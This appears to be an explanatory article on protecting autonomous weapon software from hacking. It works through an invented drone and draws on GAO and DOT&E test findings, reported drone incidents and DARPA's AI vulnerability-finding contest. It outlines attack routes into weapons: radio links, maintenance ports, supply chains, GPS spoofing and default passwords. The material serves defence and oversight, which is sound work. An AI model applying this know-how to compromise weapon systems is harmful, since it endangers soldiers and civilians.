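# Protecting autonomous weapon software from hacking over its service life

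## How autonomous weapon software works and how it can be hacked

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Software selects the targets, steers the weapon, runs its radios and controls the release of its munitions. An enemy who alters that software could disable the weapon or its sensors, or turn it against the side that launched it. Protecting the software takes sustained work because armed forces keep weapons for decades and very large programs always contain errors. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. The F-35, a piloted fighter, has more than 20 million lines. Even at the lower rates, a program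 of that size would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. An attacker may need only one error that affects security, although many do not.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely operated weapons

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, and depends on who picks the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track them, rank them, time the shot and home in without help. A remotely operated platform is actively controlled by an operator in another location, as Predator and Reaper drones are by American crews. The directive also has a category for operator-supervised weapons, which count as autonomous because they pick their own targets, although a person watches and can stop them.

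Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and note that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it. They consider it very broad because it includes missile interceptors and even landmines. Other writers prefer much narrower definitions. The breadth matters little for the study of hacking, because a purely mechanical mine has no software to attack.

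The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is a bigger difficulty. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. But an operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The Altius is therefore semi-autonomous by design choice and operating procedure. If a software setting enforces that choice, an intruder could make the drone autonomous by changing the setting. Russia's V2U, a drone that circles before diving on its target, seems to be autonomous already. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, and Ukrainian intelligence reported its use in February 2025.

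The American definitions may have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

### An example drone

Real weapon software is mostly secret, so this section uses an invented drone, the Plover, as an example. An army owns 400 Plovers and expects to fly them for 25 years. Each carries two small missiles and can circle for six hours over an area an operator has marked on a map, searching for vehicles that carry air-defence radars.

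Before a flight, the operator draws the search area at the ground station, a trailer of computers and radios. The datalink, an encrypted two-way radio, carries the plan to the aircraft and brings back video and status reports. On board, the flight-control computer reads the gyroscopes, the airspeed sensor and the satellite-navigation receiver many times a second, and moves the control surfaces to keep the Plover level and on course. A separate mission computer holds the route, the boundary of the search area and the rules for releasing a missile. It passes camera images to the target-recognition model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures. The model scores how closely an object resembles a radar vehicle. If the score is high enough and the object lies inside the boundary, the mission computer releases a missile. The operator can call off an attack as long as the datalink works, but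 if the link drops, the Plover continues without the operator.

After the aircraft lands, a technician plugs a maintenance laptop into a port behind a panel on the fuselage, copies the fault logs and installs any new software. The laptop gets that software from the manufacturer's update server.

Suppose the mission computer's program for reading messages never checks the length of incoming messages. That omission is a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker could use. (An unchanged factory password on the maintenance port would be a configuration vulnerability.) To use the flaw, an enemy programmer has to build an exploit, a working method of attack, which might shift the boundary of the search area until it covers a friendly base. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it or has not yet repaired it, and during that time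 the army has no fix to install.

The repair is a patch, a change to the installed software. Here it might be a few lines that reject overlong messages, which a programmer could write in an afternoon. Installing it on every fielded Plover, meaning every one in operational use, takes far longer because some are at sea and others are in sealed containers. The exposure window runs from the day an attacker could first use the flaw to the day the last affected drone is patched. It may open years before the defenders learn of the flaw.

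### Routes into the weapon

Radio links are the most obvious way in, since a receiver has to process signals from outside. Encryption keeps most strangers from sending the Plover a valid command, but it doesn't protect against someone who has stolen the key, and the radio's own software may contain flaws. A remote intruder can gain extensive control of a vehicle. Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers revealed that they could take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain civilian cars on the road.

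*Weaponssecurity Comply or Explain* (van de Pol, 2021), a master's thesis at Leiden University, lists radios, radars and maintenance ports as openings that remain after a weapon is disconnected from other networks. The maintenance laptop is a particular risk because it connects to one Plover after another and also to the update server. Malicious software on one laptop could therefore reach a whole squadron without any radio signal.

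An enemy can also attack earlier, through suppliers. The Plover's manufacturer buys the radio, the navigation receiver and the operating system from other companies, and if an enemy tampers with one of those products, it can reach the aircraft through normal delivery. The Department of Defense lists infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of weapon failure. The update server is an even more valuable target because all 400 aircraft accept software from it.

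In war, the enemy may also capture the device itself, a risk that office networks seldom face. Engineers who recover a crashed Plover can copy its software, look for vulnerabilities at leisure and try to extract its encryption keys. What they learn applies to the 399 Plovers still flying. For this reason, the directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms as well as cybersecurity.

Insiders don't need to find a vulnerability, because a technician, programmer or operator already has access to the system. They may misuse that access for money, under threat or out of conviction. A careless insider who plugs in an infected drive can do similar damage. In 2019, the states that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations endorsed a non-binding principle that covers several of these routes of attack. Under it, anyone developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards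 against hacking and false data, and the risk that terrorist groups will get hold of them.

### Hacking, jamming and false signals

Hacking, in the strict sense, means getting into a weapon's computers to read, change or control what is there, though news reports often use the word for any electronic trouble with a drone. Jamming is a cruder attack that drowns out a signal with radio noise. A jammed Plover loses its datalink or satellite navigation until the noise stops, but its software is unchanged.

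Spoofing means sending false data. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can make an intact receiver report a position 50 kilometres from the aircraft's true one, and the flight-control computer, though working correctly, will then steer to the wrong place. Scharre also describes what he calls behavioral hacking, in which an enemy learns how a weapon reacts and exploits this, for instance by luring it away with a decoy. Attacks on the target-recognition model are similar in some ways but also raise separate problems.

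Hacking, jamming and spoofing need different remedies. A patch fixes the software flaw that a hacker used. Against jamming, engineers need better antennas, other frequencies or a way to navigate without satellites. A software change can sometimes help with spoofing, for example by comparing the satellite position with gyroscope readings and rejecting sudden jumps. Attackers can also combine methods. For example, someone who has already tampered with the Plover's search area could jam its datalink so that the operator cannot call off an attack.

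### Three early incidents

Three incidents between 2008 and 2011 still shape discussion of the subject, though all involved remotely controlled American drones rather than autonomous weapons.

Militants in Iraq watched live video from Predator drones using software such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in December 2009. The article's opening paragraphs, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009), attribute the interceptions to an unprotected communications link on some of the aircraft. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* dates the discovery to December 2008, when American forces captured a militant whose laptop held video files, but other reports give July 2009. A senior defense official said anonymously in Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone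 spy video feeds* that there was no evidence that militants had jammed or taken control of the aircraft.

The debate since has been over whether the interception counts as hacking. The Christian Science Monitor's *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'* (2009) is right in the strict sense, because the militants received an unencrypted broadcast and nobody entered the aircraft's computers. The lack of encryption was still a vulnerability. James Clapper, then undersecretary of defense for intelligence, reviewed the incident and concluded that it had exposed a flaw in the drone fleet's security.

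The malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan, came closer to the controls. Shachtman (2011), in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell*, described a virus in the drone "cockpits" that recorded pilots' keystrokes. He wrote that base officials knew about it for two weeks but didn't tell the 24th Air Force, the unit responsible for network defence, which learned of it from the press. Two days later, Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) contradicted this account, stating that the 24th Air Force found the malware on 15 September and then told the base. It also denied that the malware was a keystroke logger, describing it as a common program for stealing login details.

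Both accounts agree that malware had reached computers that supported drone operations, which is the most important point for weapon security. The Air Force said that these computers belonged to the ground control system and were on their own network, and that the malware was on portable hard drives approved for moving files between systems. It also said that the flight controls were separate and stayed secure, and the press's sources knew of no disrupted mission. Whether the malware recorded keystrokes remains unresolved. F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011) repeated the keystroke claim on 28 October, two weeks after the official denial, but it referred its audience to the original press report, so it adds little independent confirmation.

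In December 2011 Iranian television showed an almost undamaged RQ-170, an unarmed American stealth surveillance drone. The United States acknowledged the loss and asked for the aircraft back. Iranian officials said an electronic warfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that his colleagues had jammed the drone's datalink and then fed it false navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and no public evidence has settled the dispute. The attack the engineer described would have used jamming and spoofing, without breaking into the drone's software. Iranian engineers certainly had the aircraft to study, and Iran later displayed what it called a working copy.

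### How autonomy changes the risk

The Predator interceptions and the engineer's story about the RQ-170 both begin with a radio link. A remotely operated drone is of little use without its link, but an autonomous one can fly with its radio off or with no radio at all, so an enemy cannot break in that way. Just Security reports that the V2U's onboard sensors and software let it work where radio control is impossible.

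Scharre thought that cutting a weapon's communications link to protect it from hacking was a poor reason to make it fully autonomous. Malicious software can still arrive during maintenance, and he noted that USB drives are notorious for spreading it across military systems. Without the link, the army also can't recall the weapon or give it a new task. He judged that cutting the link makes an attack somewhat less likely but its possible consequences far worse.

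He starts his reasoning about consequences with what he calls damage potential, the harm a weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the warhead, the number of munitions, the weapon's speed and reach, and the delay before anyone steps in. He compares two munitions that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that someone has chosen, while Israel's Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both carried the same faulty targeting software, the Harpy would have many more chances to hit the wrong target, and its operators might be unable to call it back.

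The total damage potential grows with the fleet. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. Scharre therefore argues that armed forces should count the damage potential of every weapon of that type in use at the time. With 60 Plovers in the air, one exploit could affect 120 missiles.

Remotely operated drones also share software, but they have a human operator who can stop a flaw from leading to a shot. Thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, and a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces can dismiss it as an enemy trick. Scharre's best evidence comes from accidents rather than hacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. Their crews were able to halt the systems, and Scharre thinks a fully autonomous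 Patriot could have destroyed many more.

The Patriot case also shows how weak this safeguard can be. A human operator authorised the first of those shots, and Army researchers later criticised crews for trusting the automation too readily. An operator who approves whatever appears on the screen would be little help against a hacker. Scharre also points out that a ship's crew can physically disable a gun on its deck, but a remote supervisor has to act through software, so one intrusion might both misdirect the weapon and block the order to stop. The case for keeping a person involved therefore depends on whether that person can notice misuse in time and stop it by means the intruder does not control.

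### Managing vulnerabilities over a service life

Nobody can remove every flaw before a weapon enters service, so its owners have to keep dealing with flaws for as long as they keep the weapon. For the Plover, the army and its suppliers keep searching the software for vulnerabilities, and someone decides which ones to fix, how soon, and whether any aircraft should stay on the ground until then. Engineers write the patch, testers check that it hasn't broken anything, and an official accepts the remaining risk. Technicians then install the new software on all 400 aircraft, each of which needs a way to tell a genuine update from a forgery. Meanwhile, other staff watch for signs that an enemy has already exploited the flaw. The work then begins again, because researchers and enemies keep finding old flaws and every patch may introduce new ones.

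## Finding vulnerabilities in weapon software

An army can repair only the vulnerabilities it knows about, so it has to keep looking for others. The search methods differ mainly in what they require, which may be a list of components, the source code, a running copy of the program or the weapon itself. Nearly all public evidence on how well these methods work is American and concerns weapons or military networks in general. Very little is specific to autonomous weapons, although they run similar software.

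### Matching component lists against public records

A software bill of materials lists every software component in a product, with its version. The Plover's manufacturer wrote the mission computer's message reader itself but bought the operating system. It took dozens of smaller components, such as the code that decompresses camera images, from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites Department of Defense reports that weapons commonly contain commercial and open-source software and inherit any flaws in it.

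When someone reports a flaw in a widely used component, it usually gets an entry in a public catalogue, the best known of which is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry has an identifying number and lists the affected versions. Although the number of new entries surged in 2026, a simple program can still compare them with the Plover's list every night. If version 2.3 of the image decompressor appears in both, the army knows by morning which aircraft have the flaw, without anyone inspecting them.

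The method depends on an accurate list. Suppliers may leave out components deep inside their products, and a list that was right at delivery goes out of date when technicians update some aircraft and not others. The army therefore needs a separate record for each of its 400 Plovers. Matching also raises false alarms, since an aircraft may carry a faulty component without using the faulty part of it.

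The main weakness of checking a list of a weapon's software components against a public catalogue of flaws is that it finds only flaws already published. It would not find the missing length check in the Plover's message reader, because nobody outside the company has examined that code, or an unchanged factory password. An enemy can also compare the list with the same catalogue, so armies have good reason to keep it secret.

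### Analysing the code

Engineers can look for unknown flaws in the manufacturer's own programs by examining the source code, the text that programmers write. Experts may read the most sensitive parts line by line, but nobody can read millions of lines that carefully. Static analysis tools scan the code automatically, without running it. Many of them trace data from where it enters the program to where it could do harm. In the message reader, such a tool would find that the length of each message comes from the radio, follow that number through the program, and warn where the program copies the message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits.

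These tools issue many false warnings as well. Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, implies that no tool can decide correctly for every program whether it will misbehave in a given way. Every tool therefore misses some flaws or flags some harmless code, and most do both. Static analysis is also poor at finding bad design. If the designers meant every user to see every file, the code that allows this contains no error for a tool to flag.

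The analysts also need the source code, which a manufacturer may refuse to hand over unless the contract requires it. Without it, they have to work from the machine code installed on the aircraft. This is slower, and much of what the programmers intended is not visible in machine code.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) platform, a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, was found to have flaws in both its code and its design. Its applications support drone operations, though it isn't itself a weapon. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and said it had one working in a field test eight weeks later. On 5 September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk"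 because an enemy could likely gain lasting access undetected.

BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) reports that any authorised user could open all of the system's applications and data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One of these had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still required assessment, some of which may have turned out to be harmless.

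Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform, which leaves open whether the other companies' applications had any. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army sort and mitigate vulnerabilities. The Army also told Pomerleau that it had mitigated several of the risks (*Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). These replies mostly dispute whether the findings were still current, not whether they were correct in September. Security reviews are meant to find such problems in a prototype, which is much better than finding them in a fielded system.

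The job has since grown. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors on the platform in August 2026, and Army leaders said cybersecurity had shaped its design. That summer, about 10,000 soldiers took part in an exercise built mainly around NGC2. According to DefenseScoop, the Army will extend the system beyond the two divisions that tested it but may drop some parts.

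### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on malformed input, often millions of times, and watching for failures. To fuzz the Plover's message reader, an engineer would copy it to a laboratory computer and give the fuzzer a few valid messages. The fuzzer alters these at random, for example by flipping bits or inserting huge numbers, and feeds each variant to the program. Most modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each variant reaches. They then make further changes to the variants that reached new code, and so gradually get deeper into the program. Before long the fuzzer would probably produce a message too long for its block of memory, and the program would crash.

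Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so engineers can reproduce the fault and waste less time on false alarms than they do with static analysis. But a fuzzer detects only the failures that engineers have programmed it to recognise. If a malformed message moved the boundary of the Plover's search area, nothing would crash, and a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss the fault. For flight software, engineers can connect the fuzzer to a simulator and count a sudden dive or a departure from the route as a failure. Researchers have done this with PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilots used in many civilian drones.

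Fuzzers also get stuck at checks that random changes rarely satisfy. If the program rejects every message that lacks the right 32-bit code, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. A fuzzer that tries 1,000 messages a second would need 50 days on average to pass once. Engineers usually remove the check from the test copy or program the fuzzer to calculate the code.

Weapon software is harder to fuzz than office software because it depends on gyroscopes, radios and other hardware. Engineers have to connect the real parts, which is slow, or imitate them in software, which takes a lot of work and may not be accurate. Fuzzing an armed aircraft in service would be reckless. In tests that GAO reviewed, even scanning, a much gentler technique that mostly identifies what a system is running, shut down parts of some weapon systems. One test was stopped over safety concerns after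 the team had scanned the system.

### Simulated attacks

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the whole system as an enemy would. A red team goes further by imitating a particular kind of enemy, often without warning the operators. Both need a working system, skilled people and permission to cause some disruption, but they can find problems that code analysis and fuzzing tend to miss, such as flaws in how components interact or how people use them.

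One weapon in GAO's 2018 review had a sensible system of user permissions, but its internal communications were unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password off the internal network and log in as the administrator. A review of the permission system alone might have found nothing wrong.

GAO read reports of the Department of Defense's cybersecurity tests of selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major weapon programmes, among others. It concluded that nearly all the major programmes operationally tested in those years had vulnerabilities that could compromise their missions. In one case, two testers needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw. A third team made a message appear on users' screens telling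 them to insert two quarters to continue.

The testers mostly used simple tools. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the teams looked up on the internet. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, which shows how weak it was. A test official reasonably objected to such timings, since an enemy who can spend months on a system hardly cares whether guessing a password takes hours or days.

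The people responsible already knew about some of the vulnerabilities. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but it had not been put in place, and they blamed the contractor. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that were already on record.

These findings are dated. The weapons were still under development, so their makers may have fixed the flaws before fielding them. GAO also expected the results to reflect practices from before the department began more serious reforms in 2014. It chose the nine programme offices deliberately, not at random. For secrecy, it named neither the offices nor the weapons, so readers cannot tell how many of the systems, if any, were autonomous.

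### Why a clean test does not show that a system is secure

Testing can prove that a weapon's software has a vulnerability, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the software is secure, partly because testers have so little time. According to GAO, most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, while an enemy may have years.

Suppose the Plover has 40 usable vulnerabilities, each so obscure that a two-week test has only a 1% chance of finding it. If those chances are independent, the probability that the test finds nothing is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%. An enemy working at the same rate for two years would find about 16 of the 40 on average and would almost certainly find at least one. The army could therefore receive a clean report on an aircraft that a patient enemy will break into.

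Testers with limited time also look for the easiest way in rather than every way in. If the manufacturer then repairs only the flaw they used, an intruder may get in just as easily through another. The tests in the 2018 review generally left out industrial control systems, devices without an internet connection and counterfeit parts. One weapon depended on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack. In other tests, the weapon's links to outside systems were simulated or restricted, so the testers couldn't fully try the routes an intruder might take.

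The result also depends on who is attacking. One system in the review kept out remote attackers but failed against insiders and unauthorised people with physical access. A Plover that passed a test by radio might still be vulnerable to anyone with access to its maintenance port.

Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity assessment. They cited security measures they had installed, such as access controls. Others dismissed bad results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency disagreed, saying that the extra information helps make up for limits on the testers' time and money that real enemies don't face. Their argument is persuasive for a weapon that will be in service for 25 years, since an enemy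 will have plenty of time to steal documents or study a captured aircraft.

### American weapon testing since 2018

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that the programmes it selected had carried out or planned more cybersecurity testing during development than past programmes had. It didn't examine the tests in depth, so it offers little evidence on whether the weapons became harder to attack. The report focused on contracts, and three of the five programmes it reviewed had awarded theirs without any cybersecurity requirements. The defence department's own guidance warns, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." Without such requirements, a manufacturer might charge extra for security work, or for cooperation with testers, that the army had assumed it was buying.

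More recent results come from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated six of the 12 systems it assessed as survivable, two as partially survivable and four as not survivable. It attributed the shortfalls primarily to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, were rated survivable. The rise to 50% may reflect real progress, but 12 systems are too few to be sure, and the rating also covers physical threats such as missiles.

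DOT&E also runs a programme that tests how military units cope with cyberattacks, mainly during exercises. It supported more than 70 assessments in the 2025 fiscal year, and its red teams found it harder than before to get into networks and stay there. DOT&E also said the teams needed more resources to improve their capabilities and capacity. Better defences and under-resourced red teams would both make break-ins rarer, and the report does not show how much each contributed.

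Some of the old limits on testing remain. DOT&E judged testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, and the limitations it listed included networks and subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test. At the Air Force's air operations centres, which plan and direct air campaigns, operational constraints and poor support from the programme office kept testers from collecting usable data on a new software suite. For two software updates to the AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, DOT&E planned to rely on a self-assessment, a discussion exercise, earlier test results and a review of current threats. It was also still working with universities and other partners on methods for attacking systems that contain AI. These methods matter more for autonomous weapons than for most others.

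GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that fewer major programmes had completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant stage of development than a year earlier. Among programmes on a faster track, which should deliver within five years, only four of 19 had completed the recommended assessments or planned to do so before their next stage, compared with three of 12 the year before. The projects to modernise the B-52 bomber's engines and radar plan to run two key cybersecurity tests after production has begun. Late tests can still find flaws, but the programme then has less time and money to fix them, and the faulty equipment may already be installed.

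DOT&E may not be able to compensate for this. In a separate audit in June, GAO warned that the push to field weapons faster could outpace the office, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The auditors wrote that staff cuts since May 2025 limit "the depth and breadth of oversight" DOT&E can provide, Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported.

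### Outside researchers

Armies can also invite people who don't work for them or for the manufacturer to search the software for vulnerabilities. Outsiders bring different habits and haven't spent years assuming that a particular part is safe. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, went to the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2019 to look for such people. The Register's *US military swoops into DEF CON seeking a few good hackers* (2019) reported that the military wanted people to find bugs its own hackers had missed.

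At the same conference, seven vetted hackers spent two days in a hotel suite attacking the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, which collects video and sensor data in flight on the F-15, a piloted fighter. The Air Force and the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, arranged the test through a contractor, according to *Hackers Find Serious Vulnerabilities in an F-15 Fighter Jet System* (2019). The hackers tried malware and pliers. They found vulnerabilities that could have shut the station down completely, according to The Washington Post's *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet* (2019).

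The same group had run similar tests in November 2018, but without touching the device. The Air Force had tried to fix the bugs they found, but some repairs failed and the hackers found the same bugs again on their second visit, according to an extract from the Post's article in The National Interest's *How to Kill an F-15 Eagle in Battle*. Physical access let the group try attacks that had been impossible before, and retesting exposed failed repairs that the Air Force might otherwise have trusted.

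The hackers attacked one data system, in a hotel. They did not take control of an F-15, though some headlines might give the impression that they did, and it is unclear from public accounts whether an intruder could have gone from the data system to the flight controls. Outside researchers can examine only what the army shows them. Secrecy makes this a bigger obstacle for weapons than for commercial software, because the army has to vet each researcher and may be unwilling to hand over its most sensitive components, which are often the ones that most need outside review.

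### Automated search with AI

All these methods rely on scarce experts, so researchers have tried to automate the work. The largest public trial was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their "cyber reasoning systems" had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help.

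The systems combined large language models with older tools such as fuzzers. Typically, a model reads the code, picks out suspicious parts and proposes an input that might trigger a flaw. The system then runs the program on that input, because a language model can describe a flaw convincingly when none exists. If the program crashes, the flaw is real, and the model writes a repair and tests the program again.

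DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final results of a contest in which the organisers planted flaws in programs to measure how many the competing systems missed. Across 54 million lines of code, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. An individual system may have done much worse than the combined total suggests.

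The teams patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%, which is about 80% of the 54 they found. The main text of DARPA's announcement mistakenly gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that were patched, while the correction at the end correctly gives it as the share of all planted flaws. Early reports gave lower rates, 77% found and 61% patched, because DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws.

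The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The maintainers of one C program had discovered and patched one of the six C flaws in parallel. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the Java flaws but, as CyberScoop noted, for none of the C flaws. The sample is small, but the lack of C patches matters for weapon software because programmers often use C for software that controls hardware directly, including flight computers.

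DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the rewards companies pay outside researchers for reporting a flaw, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the machines look cheaper than they were. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these, and several teams could complete the same one. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found, although the same money also paid for the patches and for finding the 18 real flaws. That is still cheap for security work, and language models have improved considerably since then.

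Automation could create a new weakness if the same AI model both writes a weapon's software and checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses this with a model from older research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the builder makes a flaw in a piece of work, and t the chance that the tester misses it. Both vary between pieces. The share of pieces with a missed flaw is the product of the averages of b and t, plus their covariance, which is positive when the builder and tester tend to do worse on the same pieces.

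Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 100 of them difficult. The builder makes a flaw in 1% of the easy functions and 50% of the difficult ones, while the tester misses 10% of flaws in easy functions and 80% in difficult ones. About 41 flaws will escape. Multiplying the average flaw rate, 5.9%, by the average miss rate, 17%, gives only about 10, because it ignores that the builder's mistakes are concentrated where the tester is weakest.

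People share blind spots too, so some of this effect is unavoidable. Ghanem hypothesizes that a common AI model, or even different models trained on the same public code, would make it worse. Experiments on pairs of programs written by AI suggest this, although, as Ghanem acknowledges, nobody has yet measured it across building, defending and attacking software together. Ghanem also cites an experiment in which merely renaming parts of a program reversed GPT-4's classification of it as vulnerable or safe in about one case in six. GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact figure is weak evidence about current ones. An army can reduce the risk by using different models along with fuzzers and static analysis tools, whose errors have other causes.

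### From open-source code to weapons

Before the final, DARPA explained that it wants the systems to work on private code as well as open source. There is no obvious reason why a system that finds a missing length check in a public program couldn't find one in the Plover's message reader. But the systems in the contest were given source code that they could run on ordinary computers. The army might own only the machine code, and the program may need the Plover's hardware to run. Language models' training data also probably included a good deal about popular open-source programs, but it contained nothing about a secret radio protocol. If the code is classified, the army can't send it to a commercial company's servers and would have to run the models on its own secure computers.

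Open-source autopilots such as PX4 are closer to weapon software than most programs in the contest. They read sensors and control aircraft, and researchers can run them in a simulator. Finding vulnerabilities in PX4 would be better evidence that a tool could find them in the Plover's flight-control computer than finding them in a database. It would still be weak evidence that the tool could find flaws in the mission computer's rules for releasing missiles, which have no civilian equivalent. To test those rules, engineers would first have to define a wrong release precisely enough for a machine to recognise one.

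The results apply most directly to the open-source components inside weapons, because the code there is identical. The army can search the Plover's image decompressor with the tools that DARPA arranged for the contest teams to publish. An enemy can run the same search without capturing a Plover.

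## Deciding which vulnerabilities to fix, and how soon

Armies find more vulnerabilities than they can fix at once, and choosing among them became harder in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities in software of all kinds by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400.

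Software flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed. The AI company Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) described a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed, although some reports were probably too recent for maintainers to have acted on them.

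If an army could predict which 1.4% of flaws would be exploited, it could leave most of the others until the next routine update. But that figure covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and an enemy who has found a way into a weapon has good reason to keep it hidden until a war.

### From a report to a decision

When the Plover's security team receives a report of a flaw, it first checks whether the faulty component is on the aircraft, and in which version. It then works out whether an attacker could get data to the faulty code, for instance by radio or through the maintenance port. Intelligence services and other users of the component may know whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. Finally, the team judges how misuse would affect the mission. A flaw that moves the search boundary could kill friendly troops, so it is more serious than one that garbles the fault log.

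Many organisations start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst records how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is and what access it requires. They also record how far the attacker could read data, change it or stop the system from working. A fixed formula turns these entries into a base score, which does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or what the component does in a particular product.

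Two invented flaws show how badly the base score can mislead the Plover's owners. The first is in the image decompressor. On a website that uses the same decompressor, a stranger could upload a malicious picture and take full control of the server, so the flaw scores 9.8 ("critical") under version 3.1 of CVSS. On the Plover, the decompressor receives pictures only from the aircraft's own camera, and an enemy has no practical way to send it anything else. The second flaw is in a commercial program that stores settings and also runs in office printers. It lets anyone who plugs into the device change one stored value, and it scores 2.4 ("low") because the attacker needs physical access and can alter very little. On the Plover, that value is the boundary of the search area, and an infected maintenance laptop could change it on one aircraft after another.

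CVSS lets owners adjust the score to their own circumstances. If the army rates the damage to stored data as high and the accuracy of that data as vital, the settings flaw's score rises to 6.4. That is still "medium", because the formula lowers the score when a flaw requires physical access. Version 3.1 also has no entry for danger to people. Version 4.0 added one in 2023.

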